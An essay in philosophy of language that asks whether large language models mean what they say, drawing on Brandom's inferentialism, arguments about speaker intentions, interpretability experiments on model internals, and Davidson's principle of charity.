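*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) reports Robert Brandom's objection that dispositions cannot account for the difference between what people do and what they ought to do. His own theory, normative inferentialism, starts from what people ought to do. A speaker who asserts something makes a commitment that others may hold her to. She is committed to whatever follows from the claim, gives up the right to make incompatible claims, and owes reasons if somebody challenges it. If her reasons are good enough, she is entitled to the claim. The claim's meaning lies in what it commits and entitles people to, and in what it rules out.

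Many of these connections are what Brandom, following Sellars, calls material inferences. "This is an apple" commits a speaker to "This is a fruit" without needing the premise that all apples are fruits. "This apple is red" rules out "This apple is green".

Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping. Suppose Omar, a waiter, and Ruth, his manager, are talking about the man at table four.

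| What they say | Ruth's score for Omar |
|---|---|
| Omar: "He ate his hamburger." | He is committed to this, and so to the man's having eaten something. He is entitled to it, because he served the table. |
| Ruth: "There's an untouched hamburger on his plate." | He has the same commitments, but has lost his entitlement unless he can answer her. |
| Omar: "That's the second one. He ordered two." | He has taken on a new commitment, about the order. If it stands, he is entitled to his first claim again. |
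| Ruth: "The order slip says one." | He is entitled to neither claim. |
| Omar: "Then he can't have eaten it." | He has withdrawn both claims, and with them "he ate something". He is now committed to the man's not having eaten the hamburger. |

Omar keeps a score for Ruth as well, and the two may disagree. Suppose Ruth knows that the kitchen puts peanuts in its hamburgers, and Omar doesn't. When he first spoke, she could count him as committed to the claim that the man had eaten peanuts, although he would have denied it. Brandom can therefore allow for error, because what a claim commits a speaker to can differ from what he is disposed to infer from it. If the girl means plus and says 5, she has made a mistake, even if she was always going to say 5.

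The theory achieves this, but it has a drawback. Block wanted to explain meaning in other terms, whereas Brandom is wary of any attempt to reduce norms to non-normative facts. The sceptic can still ask what made it true that the girl had committed herself to plus and not to quus, and Brandom's answer will appeal to another norm.

### Whether a model undertakes commitments

Arai and Tsugawa argue that the design of language models fits Brandom's theory. Programmers used to write logical rules into language programs. A language model instead learns from text to infer "fruit" from "apple", without first learning a general premise. Arai and Tsugawa compare this to material inference. Brandom also explains reference using anaphora, the relation between a pronoun and an earlier expression. When the model BERT processes "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", one of its components links "it"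 strongly to "that" and "pig".

These similarities are real, but they concern the causal side of the theory. The pig example shows that the model's processing of one word depends on other words. Any functional role theorist could cite this dependence, but it is not evidence of a commitment.

Arai and Tsugawa find the norms in training on human feedback, where they treat a bad rating as a sanction of the kind Brandom describes. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model's error on a pair of answers is −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is its score for the preferred answer, r₂ is its score for the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Scores of 2 and 1 give an error of about 0.31, and reversing them raises it to about 1.31. Training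 the reward model to reduce this error therefore pushes its scores towards the order that people chose.

The formula depends on which answer people preferred but not on why they preferred it, so a false answer and a rude one can lose in the same way. Ruth, by contrast, challenged a particular claim, and Omar had the chance to defend it.

Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth, for chatbots, is a matter of consensus between models and the people who talk to them. They expect that if "Apples are rainbow-coloured" replaced "Apples are red" throughout the training text, the model would come to agree with it, and they take this to show that the model has no secure connection with the world. But if the raters approved of the sentence too, the consensus theory would seem to make it true, and the problem of error would return for the whole group. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge other difficulties,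 including that Brandom's theory starts from whole propositions while a model computes with continuous vectors, and they leave open whether models really use concepts in reasoning.

They credit Emma Borg (2025) and Havlík's *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) with already suggesting the merits of an inferentialist approach. Havlík finds inferentialism more plausible than theories that tie words to things, because models use words appropriately without such ties. But he thinks that Brandom's basic unit, the sentence, is too small, since the same sentence can mean different things in different contexts. In his view, words get their meanings from their relations to everything else in a corpus large enough that more text would not change those meanings. This suits the way models learn, but it makes error harder to explain. If many people in the corpus write "infer" when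 they should have written "imply", their usage helps determine what "infer" means. Havlík says that errors in the data affect how well models work, but he doesn't explain what makes them errors.

The main objection to treating models as speakers in Brandom's sense is that they bear no consequences for what they say. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes being sensitive to norms from being responsible under them. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a user corrects it, the model apologises and changes its answer, but it may make the same mistake in the next conversation. Leighton calls its outputs "commitment-apt" because they can function as commitments in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy or use the model. If a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the hamburgers contain no peanuts, the customer will blame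 the restaurant. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, agrees that sophisticated behaviour is not enough for understanding, which depends on normative statuses that current models lack.

Whether a speaker can keep track of her own claims, notice that two of them conflict, and give one up is a better test of commitment than whether she bears consequences for them. Someone who writes an anonymous pamphlet may never face any consequences, yet she has made claims and is committed to whatever follows from them. Penalising a model in training wouldn't be enough either, since we also adjust a kitchen scale that gives the wrong weight. Leighton asks for a similar ability in a system, which would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as binding on later answers, and take responsibility for reconciling the two.

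Leighton denies that written-out reasoning or stored memories are enough, because they only give the model more text from which to predict the next token. But this describes the model's task and leaves open how the model performs it. Developers could also add code that keeps a list of the model's claims, checks new ones against it, and issues corrections in later conversations. Such a system would do much of what Omar did. Leighton could reply that it still wouldn't own its claims, because ownership requires self-awareness. But then the objection depends on consciousness, which Brandom's account of scorekeeping does not obviously require. The objection applies more clearly to a chatbot that forgets every conversation, because it can't hold itself to a claim it no longer has any record of, even though people can keep score of what it says.

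### The argument from intentions

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reach a stronger conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their argument has two premises:

1. For an output to have a literal meaning, whoever or whatever produces it must have suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models do not have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Her listeners may think she is talking about the cricket bat, but most of us would say that what she said is false. What she meant by "bat" seems to depend on what she intended. They then extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. A speaker in Britain may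 use "boot" for a car's luggage compartment, for example, and a speaker in Canada may use it for footwear. So something has to connect the speaker with the conventions of one language.

Leighton objects that a two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" has no elaborate intentions about her listener's state of mind. This is a good objection to Paul Grice's theory of meaning, which requires such intentions. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require much less. The intentions can be implicit, and it is enough that the child's thought explains why she says the word.

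Machines that nobody would credit with thoughts are a harder case. A board at a railway station displays "The 3.15 is ten minutes late" whenever a sensor on the line reports a delay. The sentence means that the train is late, even though nobody intended to say so today. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the engineers who installed the board decided which signals would produce which sentences. Nobody has made such decisions for a language model. The example shows that an intention need not accompany each output, but it doesn't show that a sentence can have meaning with no intention behind it. The first premise is therefore plausible, though the examples of ambiguity mostly show that intentions select among meanings that words already have.

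The second premise is weaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model uses the same vector for "bat" whether the word stands for an animal or for sports equipment, but that is true only of the initial vector. The network's layers then change it to fit the surrounding words, as in Schüle's example of "play". They also say that a network of this kind could equally well process proteins or brain scans, and has no way of knowing that its vectors stand for words. But nerve cells also lack labels showing whether their signals come from the eye or the ear.

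They add that models learn only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs they have are about tokens. But this again confuses the model's task with how it performs that task. By their own account, an implicit belief is an inner state that corresponds systematically to what it represents, and an implicit intention is a connection between such states and behaviour. To find out whether a model has such states, we need to examine it. Piwek, in *Conversational large language models are speakers*, similarly asks whether we can be sure that training does not give machines implicit intentions.

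Functional role theorists might say that a model at least means something by "and", because it follows the introduction and elimination rules, which allow it to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either one from "A and B". For the sake of argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that the model follows these rules and that such rules give "and" its meaning in human speech. They reply that the rules are only templates until something fills the places of A and B. An electronic AND-gate has the same structure, since its output is high only if both inputs are high, but it may be part of an electrical panel that represents nothing. A system expresses conjunction only if the items it joins express propositions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have argued that a model's sentences do not.

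The gate example is a good one, and it is stronger if we add that the same gate computes "and" when high voltage stands for "true" but "or" when low voltage does. The derivation that ★ meant "and" likewise assumed that the program accepted sentences that could be true or false. So the rules for "and" cannot confer meaning on their own. But functional role theorists can explain the meanings of "and" and of the sentences it connects together. In their view, "he left" gets its content from its own role, and the Ramsey-Lewis method shows how to define many terms at once. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reply works only if nothing else in the model has content, so it depends on their second premise and gives no new support for it.

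They still have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and are so useful. Suppose a model answers a question about flying mammals with "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Readers take "bat" to stand for the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that readers are pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, which gives it what they call "ersatz meaning". On their view, readers choose the interpretation from which they expect to learn most, and no interpretation is correct. Interpreting by the principle of charity is similar, except that it is supposed to discover what the model means. But people can ask a model a string of new questions about bats and learn from most of the answers, whereas if an ant happened to trace a true sentence about bats in the sand, nobody would expect its next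 one to be true as well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute the model's success to statistical patterns that stand in for meaning. A functional role theorist will want to know whether those patterns include the roles that give words their content.

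## Whether language models have the functional roles that meaning would require

If functional role semantics is right, a pattern of activations in a language model must meet three conditions to be the model's concept *burned*. It must be present when a text says or implies that something has burned, even if the text never uses the word. Later processing must depend on it, so that the model would have answered differently without it. And it must lead to roughly the conclusions that a person who grasps the concept would draw, for example that a burned hamburger tastes bad and that somebody left it on the heat too long. A pattern that meets only the first condition may be a by-product, like the warmth of a laptop, which rises when the processor is busy but doesn't help it calculate.

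### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers use a probe, a small program that learns to classify activations, to check whether a pattern is present. The engineer could label a thousand stories "burned" or "not burned", record the model's activations for each, and train the probe to find a weight for each activation. Suppose there are only two activations, with learned weights 2 and −1. A story with activations 3 and 1 scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and a story with activations 0 and 4 scores −4. If positive scores also go with burned food in new stories, the activations carry information about whether the food burned.

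That is only a correlation. In many stories burned food comes with angry customers, so the probe may be detecting anger instead. A powerful probe might also infer that the food burned from activations that record only the words "smoke" and "black". Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and testing it on an untrained network, but even a simple probe can find information that the model never uses.

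To learn whether the model uses the pattern, researchers intervene, changing the activations while the model processes a text, and watch the output. If the engineer lowers the score from 5 to −4 and the model now answers that the man ate his hamburger, the pattern affected the answer. She should also push the activations equally far in a random direction, because any large disturbance can change an answer.

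### The Othello board and the Eiffel Tower

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods on a small Transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns to place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network learned to predict legal moves almost without error from lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3", which did not include the board, the colours or the rules.

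Probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, far more accurately than from those of an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the network cannot have memorised moves for them.

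The probes had to be fairly complicated, so they, rather than the model, might have computed some of the board state. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that simple probes were enough to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Li's group had used probes to classify discs as black or white because that is how people describe the board.

This network has most of the role of "legal move". As with the chess bishop, the role doesn't require contact with pieces of wood. But the network learned which moves are allowed, not which are good. Human players want the corner squares because the opponent can never take them back, and training on random legal games gives the network no preference for them.

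In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues made a more lasting change to a model by adjusting the weights in one layer so that it would complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". The change carried over to other prompts about the tower, including ones about what stands near it, but it worked in only one direction. When a prompt asked about Rome's sights, the model did not mention the tower, whereas a person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would expect to see it there. Meng and colleagues noted that changing a fact in both directions would take two edits.

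In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry without editing anything. They trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could then say what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with real facts. It answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79 percent of the time, but only 33 percent of the time when given the mother's name and asked for her child.

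Nanda describes a mechanism that could explain this in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", the name works like a database key, and the model retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and whatever else it has stored about him. "Basketball" is not a key to the same entry, so the model would need to have stored the fact a second time to get from the sport to the man.

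Berglund and colleagues also found that models can usually reverse a fact if it is in the prompt, which narrows the gap. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from stored ones, which it would encode in its weights. In these terms, the models could draw the inference in both directions from an active state, but not from a stored one. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that after a fact was edited in a model's weights, the model often failed to update other facts that followed from the new one, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Olga Golovneva and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on reversed text as well as ordinary text reduces the asymmetry.

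People have a milder form of the same problem. Someone who can name the capital of Burkina Faso may hesitate if asked which country has Ouagadougou as its capital. She will recognise the answer when she hears it, and we don't conclude from her hesitation that she doesn't know what "is" means. The reversal finding is good evidence that models store facts differently from people, but weak evidence that they fail to grasp identity.

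### Conceptual structure from text

Studies of single facts cannot show whether a model's concepts stand in the right relations to one another overall. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with thousands of concepts of everyday objects in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. Their main model, Llama 3 70B, was trained only to predict text. They gave it example descriptions paired with words, then asked it for the word that matched a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". It gave exactly the right word about 80 percent of the time after one example and 89 percent after 24.

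They also checked whether the model was just looking up each description separately. They put the test description in the prompt as an example, paired with a nonsense label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it switched to the right word. The model's output for one concept therefore depended on the examples of other concepts in the prompt.

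Xu and colleagues then compared the model's vectors for the descriptions with human judgments. Similarities between the vectors correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar two words are in meaning, compared with 0.46 for an older kind of word vector. In another test, people had chosen the odd one out of three pictured objects, and the vectors predicted their choice 52 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, and people's agreement with one another put the ceiling at about 68 percent. The model did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture. It did much better on scales such as the speed or size of animals, where its vectors predicted people's ratings well for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature.

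Xu and colleagues present these results as evidence for conceptual role semantics, and the results do support Piantadosi and Hill's claim that text can teach a learner the right relations among concepts. But similarity doesn't capture the direction of an inference. *Dog* is as similar to *animal* as *animal* is to *dog*, but only the inference from "dog" to "animal" is valid. The study also measured activations without changing them, so it can't show that the model relies on this structure, and Xu and colleagues allow that models may not draw on these representations when they write ordinary text. Models whose structure was closer to Llama's did better on tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83 across dozens of models. But larger models trained on more text also tended to be closer to Llama, so size could account for both results.

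### The steps between a question and its answer

Two-step questions are a better test of inference, because the middle step appears in neither the question nor the answer. In 2025 a group at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute that is easier to interpret, and traced which of the substitute's features contributed to the answer, "Austin". One route went from Dallas to a group of features for Texas and then to Austin. When the group replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A second route went straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model reached its answer partly by inference and partly by association. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the group tried.

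The group also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One route estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one. This mismatch complicates the causal theorist's partial answer to Kripke, which treated carrying as one of the basic steps behind "plus". The steps the model used can still show when an answer is a mistake, but an engineer has to find them in the network and can't rely on the model's description.

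Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different method to look for the middle step in newer Claude models. They looked for representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. For each word in the vocabulary, their "Jacobian lens" finds the direction in which a small change to the activations would most raise the model's chance of producing that word, now or later in the text. The method averages the derivatives ∂h_final/∂h over a thousand texts to get a matrix J, where h is the vector at some layer and h_final is the vector from which the model computes its next word. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

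One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped "spider" for "ant". Suppose for simplicity that an activation vector has three numbers, where the first measures how strongly "spider" is present and the second measures how strongly "ant" is present. The swap turns (5, 1, 4) into (1, 5, 4), leaving the third number unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

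Over 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new middle step 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle steps took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model represented "spider" before "8", and that the swap did not work simply because the direction for "ant" contains a little "6".

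Outside attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Nanda, who leads work on understanding language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings in the model Qwen 3.6 27B and was persuaded that such a working memory exists. His attempts to reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because he made errors. With two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. He thinks the facts may have been too easy, since a model could get from champagne to Paris by combining a general "Frenchness" with "capital city", without first representing France. A post on the forum LessWrong, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the lens did worse in GPT-2 than a simpler method that applies the output step directly to the activations. Too little text probably doesn't explain this, since fitting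 the lens on 150 passages instead of 30 hardly helped, and ten were nearly enough in the tests that Gurnee and colleagues ran. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and it may do little two-step reasoning for a lens to find.

Another experiment bears on Block's requirement that thoughts have parts that can recombine. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the right new answer for all three, so different parts of the network were using the same vector. Across 16 such tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers somewhere the lens does not reach, or its representation of seven may not correspond to the word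 "seven".

This meets part of Block's requirement, since one representation of China can serve in many thoughts. Block also required the parts to combine into whole thoughts. A list of active words doesn't show how they combine, as Chalmers pointed out about *kill* and *humans*.

In the most revealing experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected inserted French sentences. So at least two states play the role of the concept *Spanish*. One drives the model's statements about the language and its inferences, and the other drives how it writes. People also speak their native language without thinking about which language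 it is, but if someone sincerely said she was speaking French while speaking Spanish, we would think something had gone badly wrong.

### Concepts that models define and then misapply

If a model uses one set of states to explain a word and another to use it, it could do one well and the other badly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found such gaps between explanation and use, but they did not examine the models' internal states to find out why. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes, but then filled in a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Afterwards, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

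Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives each relevant example the value 1 if it counts as correct and 0 if it doesn't. The right interpretation is f*. People get concepts wrong in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way. Teachers can therefore rely on a "keystone", a small set of questions that a person will answer correctly only if she has the right interpretation. If a model answers all of them correctly but its f is still not f*, they call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of that name.

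This is close to Kripke's problem about plus and quus. A teacher doesn't test pupils for quus, because no child makes that mistake. The formalism shows why she can safely ignore such possibilities with children but not with a model, which may make mistakes that no child would.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94 percent of the time. They then had to sort examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40 percent of the production tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. The reported failure rate for sorting is 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, which is equivalent to about 27 percent wrong answers.

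These rates are high, but it is hard to say how they compare with human rates. To address the worry that the tasks were too difficult, Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that a competent person wouldn't make, rather than scores from people who took the same tests. Some tasks were also a matter of judgment. In one, models had to decide whether posts from an internet forum showed a given psychological bias, and people who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree about a stranger's post. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

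A second test measured whether the models were at least consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, did far better, scoring 0.04 and 0.03.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade their own answers. Claude, for example, correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. The average rate of disagreement was 0.62 on the same kind of scale, and even o3-mini scored 0.66. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, arguing that a model that understood the concept would have graded correctly. That seems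 too strong. The procedure also asked models for slightly wrong answers, to stop them from approving everything. A model that was asked for a wrong answer, accidentally gave a right one and then approved it would seem to contradict itself, although its mistake was failing to follow the instruction. Graders can also make mistakes about concepts they understand.

### Partial meaning or a different meaning

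Of the concepts in these studies, *spider* and *France* have the strongest evidence for a human inferential role. The model can arrive at them without reading the word, and replacing them changes its conclusions as replacing a person's thought would. Most of what the experiments leave out is perception and action. The evidence is about as strong for *legal move* in Othello, whose role has less for the experiments to leave out. With *plus*, the model's answers are mostly right, but it doesn't reach them by the steps that pupils learn. People also use different methods for mental arithmetic, so this difference is no reason to say that the model means something else.

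Colour concepts are clearly partial in models that learned only from text. Xu and colleagues note that people who are blind from birth also learn about colours mainly by inference, and that their knowledge of colours differs markedly from sighted people's. Suppose a blind woman knows that blood is red, that red is closer to orange than to blue, and that drivers stop at red lights. We would say that she lacks part of what sighted people know but still understands the word "red". We would also say that she means the same thing by it as we do, because the inferences she does make agree with our use of the word and she would accept correction about the rest. We should describe a text-only model's use of "red" in the same way. Pictures could supply some of what the model lacks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the lens vectors of language models and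 vision models approximately match after one set is rotated, and that the match extends to video models. But this match, like the one Søgaard described between word vectors and images, doesn't connect the text-only model to anything red.

A partial role can also amount to a different meaning. If a model always counted "room" and "moon" as a perfect rhyme, whether it was defining, sorting or writing, we should say that it means something looser by "perfect rhyme" than the textbook definition. Lewis's proposal that a symbol need only fit most of the description allows some leeway, but no precise number of shared inferences separates a gap in knowledge from a change in meaning. The model's response when someone points out the discrepancy is a better guide. If it withdraws the example by appeal to its own definition, the example was a mistake, but if it defends the example and revises the definition,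 it probably had another concept.

GPT-4o's "ABAB" fits neither description well, because the model defined the rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a poem that didn't follow it, and could tell that the poem was wrong. The simplest explanation is that it understood the scheme but failed to carry it out, as a person can know the steps of a waltz and still dance it badly. That explanation doesn't work when a model calls its own example a slant rhyme and then denies that it is one. The model's definition then has little influence on how it uses the term, and its use fits several similar concepts as well as the exact one. The term's role therefore gives it a vaguer meaning than the definition suggests, perhaps no more than "words that sound somewhat alike".

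## The principle of charity in radical interpretation

A person's use of a word may fit several meanings about equally well, as some models' use of "slant rhyme" does. An interpreter then needs a rule for choosing between them. In 1959 N. L. Wilson proposed a rule for proper names and called it the principle of charity. He imagined a man named Charles who makes just five statements containing the name "Caesar". Wilson's rule is to take Charles to be talking about whichever individual makes the largest number of these statements true. Jackman (2003) quotes and defends this rule in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*.

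| Charles's statement | Julius Caesar | Prasutagus | One of Caesar's soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar conquered Gaul. | true | false | false |
| Caesar crossed the Rubicon. | true | false | true |
| Caesar was murdered on the Ides of March. | true | false | false |
| Caesar was addicted to the ablative absolute. | true | false | false |
| Caesar was married to Boadicea. | false | true | false |
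| **Score** | **4** | **1** | **1** |

The ablative absolute is a Latin construction that Caesar often used. Prasutagus was king of the Iceni, a British tribe, and Boadicea's husband. Julius Caesar fits more of Charles's claims than Prasutagus does, so by the principle of charity Charles is talking about Caesar and is wrong about Caesar's wife. Charity does not make all five claims true, since no one person did all five things.

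But simple counting can go wrong. If Charles had added that Caesar was king of the Iceni, lived in Britain, had two daughters and died in about AD 60, then Prasutagus would have made five of his statements true and the Roman general only four. Yet Charles may still have been talking about the general and just mixed in a few facts about a British king. Counting also fails once we include everything that a speaker's beliefs commit him to. Anyone who thinks that John has exactly three dogs is committed to John having more than one, more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on without end.

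Jackman therefore gives each commitment a weight. One commitment is more entrenched than another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that they couldn't both be true. If Charles found out that no one man did all these things, he would probably give up his belief about the Iceni and keep the one about the Rubicon. The charitable interpretation is the one that makes his most entrenched commitments true, even if another interpretation would make a larger number of his commitments true.

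### One observation and two unknowns

W. V. Quine extended the idea from names to whole languages. In his thought experiment of radical translation, a linguist meets speakers of a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one speaker says "Gavagai!" The linguist reasons that in the speaker's position she would say "Lo, a rabbit!", so she tentatively translates his sentence that way. She can then ask "Gavagai?" on other occasions and see whether he assents only when a rabbit is present.

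If her translations make the speakers say absurd things, she should suspect the translations. As Quine put it, "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation." He applied this to logic too. If a speaker assents to a compound sentence but not to one of its parts, we have reason not to translate the compound with "and". Quine later summed up his advice as "Save the obvious", meaning that sentences nearly everyone assents to should come out true. Jackman points out that this is narrower than Wilson's principle, since it gives little guidance on sentences that aren't obvious.

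Quine's student Donald Davidson saw a difficulty in the linguist's reasoning. Her evidence is that the speaker holds "Gavagai" true when a rabbit runs past. He may mean that there is a rabbit and believe that there is one, or he may mean that there is a cat and have mistaken the rabbit for one. She could work out either what the sentence means or what he believes if she knew the other, but she knows neither. Davidson described holding a sentence true as a "vector of two forces", what the speaker means and what he believes.

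Which sentences a speaker holds true depends on both what he believes and what the sentences mean. Davidson's interpreter assumes that the speaker believes roughly what she would believe in his position, and then works out what his sentences mean. Similarly, if a man is weighed while holding a suitcase, the scales show only their combined weight, but we can estimate the weight of the suitcase by assuming that he weighs about as much as other men of his build.

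### Interpreting Ona

In *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Gross describes Davidson's project as an answer to two questions. The first is what knowledge would enable someone to understand a speaker, and the second is what evidence could support that knowledge without assuming facts about meaning. Davidson answers the first with a theory of truth for the speaker's language, which states the conditions under which each of her sentences is true. He answers the second with a record of which sentences she holds true in which circumstances.

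Suppose Mara, who speaks only English, wants to interpret a woman named Ona. A boy and a dog are usually nearby. Mara says various sentences to Ona and writes down which ones Ona accepts.

| What Mara sees | Ona accepts | Ona rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The boy is wet and the dog is dry. | "Tomo bru"; "ne Kira bru" | "Kira bru"; "Tomo bru ut Kira bru" |
| The dog is wet and the boy is dry. | "Kira bru"; "ne Tomo bru" | "Tomo bru"; "Tomo bru ut Kira bru" |
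| Both are wet. | "Tomo bru"; "Kira bru"; "Tomo bru ut Kira bru" | "ne Tomo bru"; "ne Kira bru" |

*Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation* (Bennett, 1985) quotes the three stages of Davidson's procedure. The first stage identifies the logical words. Ona accepts a sentence with "ne" in front exactly when she rejects the sentence without it, and she accepts two sentences joined by "ut" exactly when she accepts both. Mara concludes that "ne" means "not" and "ut" means "and". She has already used charity, because "ut" could mean "or" if Ona reasoned badly enough to accept "the boy is wet" but reject "the boy is wet or the dog is wet". Mara assumes that Ona doesn't make such mistakes.

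The second stage deals with sentences whose truth changes with the circumstances. Ona accepts "Tomo bru" when the boy is wet and "Kira bru" when the dog is, so Mara takes "bru" to mean "wet". The logical pattern alone does not justify this, so Mara also has to assume that Ona can see whether a boy is wet. If "bru" meant "dry" and Ona were wrong every time she looked, the table would be the same and Ona would still be consistent.

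She can now write down a small theory:

- "Tomo" refers to the boy, and "Kira" refers to the dog.
- A name followed by "bru" is true at a time if and only if what the name refers to is wet at that time.
- "ne" followed by a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true.
- Two sentences joined by "ut" are true if and only if both are true.

The theory also covers sentences that Mara has never heard, such as "Kira bru ut ne Tomo bru". The rule for "ut" makes this true if and only if "Kira bru" and "ne Tomo bru" are both true. The rule for "ne" makes the second part true if and only if "Tomo bru" is not true. So the whole sentence is true if and only if the dog is wet and the boy isn't. Davidson calls a result of this form a T-sentence. Mara can test this one by saying the sentence to Ona the next time the dog comes out of the river alone.

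In the third stage, Mara interprets everything else, and she may have to accept that Ona is wrong about something. Mara learns from other sentences that "Luma" refers to the moon. Ona accepts "Luma bru" on every clear night, so she seems to think that the moon is wet. It would be more charitable to interpret "bru" as "wet or shining", but Ona rejects the word for a dry, polished pan. Mara then notices that the grass is often soaked after a clear night, although it hasn't rained. Someone who knew nothing about condensation might well think that the dew dripped from the moon. Mara therefore keeps "wet" and attributes to Ona a false belief that Mara can explain. Davidson thought that interpreters should accept this kind of "intelligible error" once a theory begins to take shape.

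A T-sentence can be true without giving the meaning of the sentence it mentions. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is true, because snow is white and grass is green, but the German sentence does not mean that grass is green. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives two requirements that exclude such cases. First, a T-sentence has to follow from axioms that work for the whole language, and an axiom that paired "Schnee" with grass would go wrong when a German pointed at snow and said "Das ist Schnee!" Second, a T-sentence has to support claims about what would have happened if things had been different. If the boy had stayed out of the river, Ona would not have accepted "Tomo bru". But if grass had been brown, Germans would still have accepted "Schnee ist weiss".

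Bennett questions an earlier step in the procedure, where Mara assumes that when Ona accepts a sentence, she holds it true. Davidson thought this assumption fairly safe, because holding true is a single attitude that people take to any sentence, so the interpreter need not distinguish one belief from another. Bennett replies that the interpreter still has to distinguish holding a sentence true from finding it probable or wanting it to be true. This is a fair point, and Mara can meet it only by watching what else Ona does. If Ona accepts "Tomo bru" and goes to find a towel, she probably isn't just expressing a wish. But Mara is then relying on assumptions about what Ona wants, as well as on the record of sentences Ona accepts.

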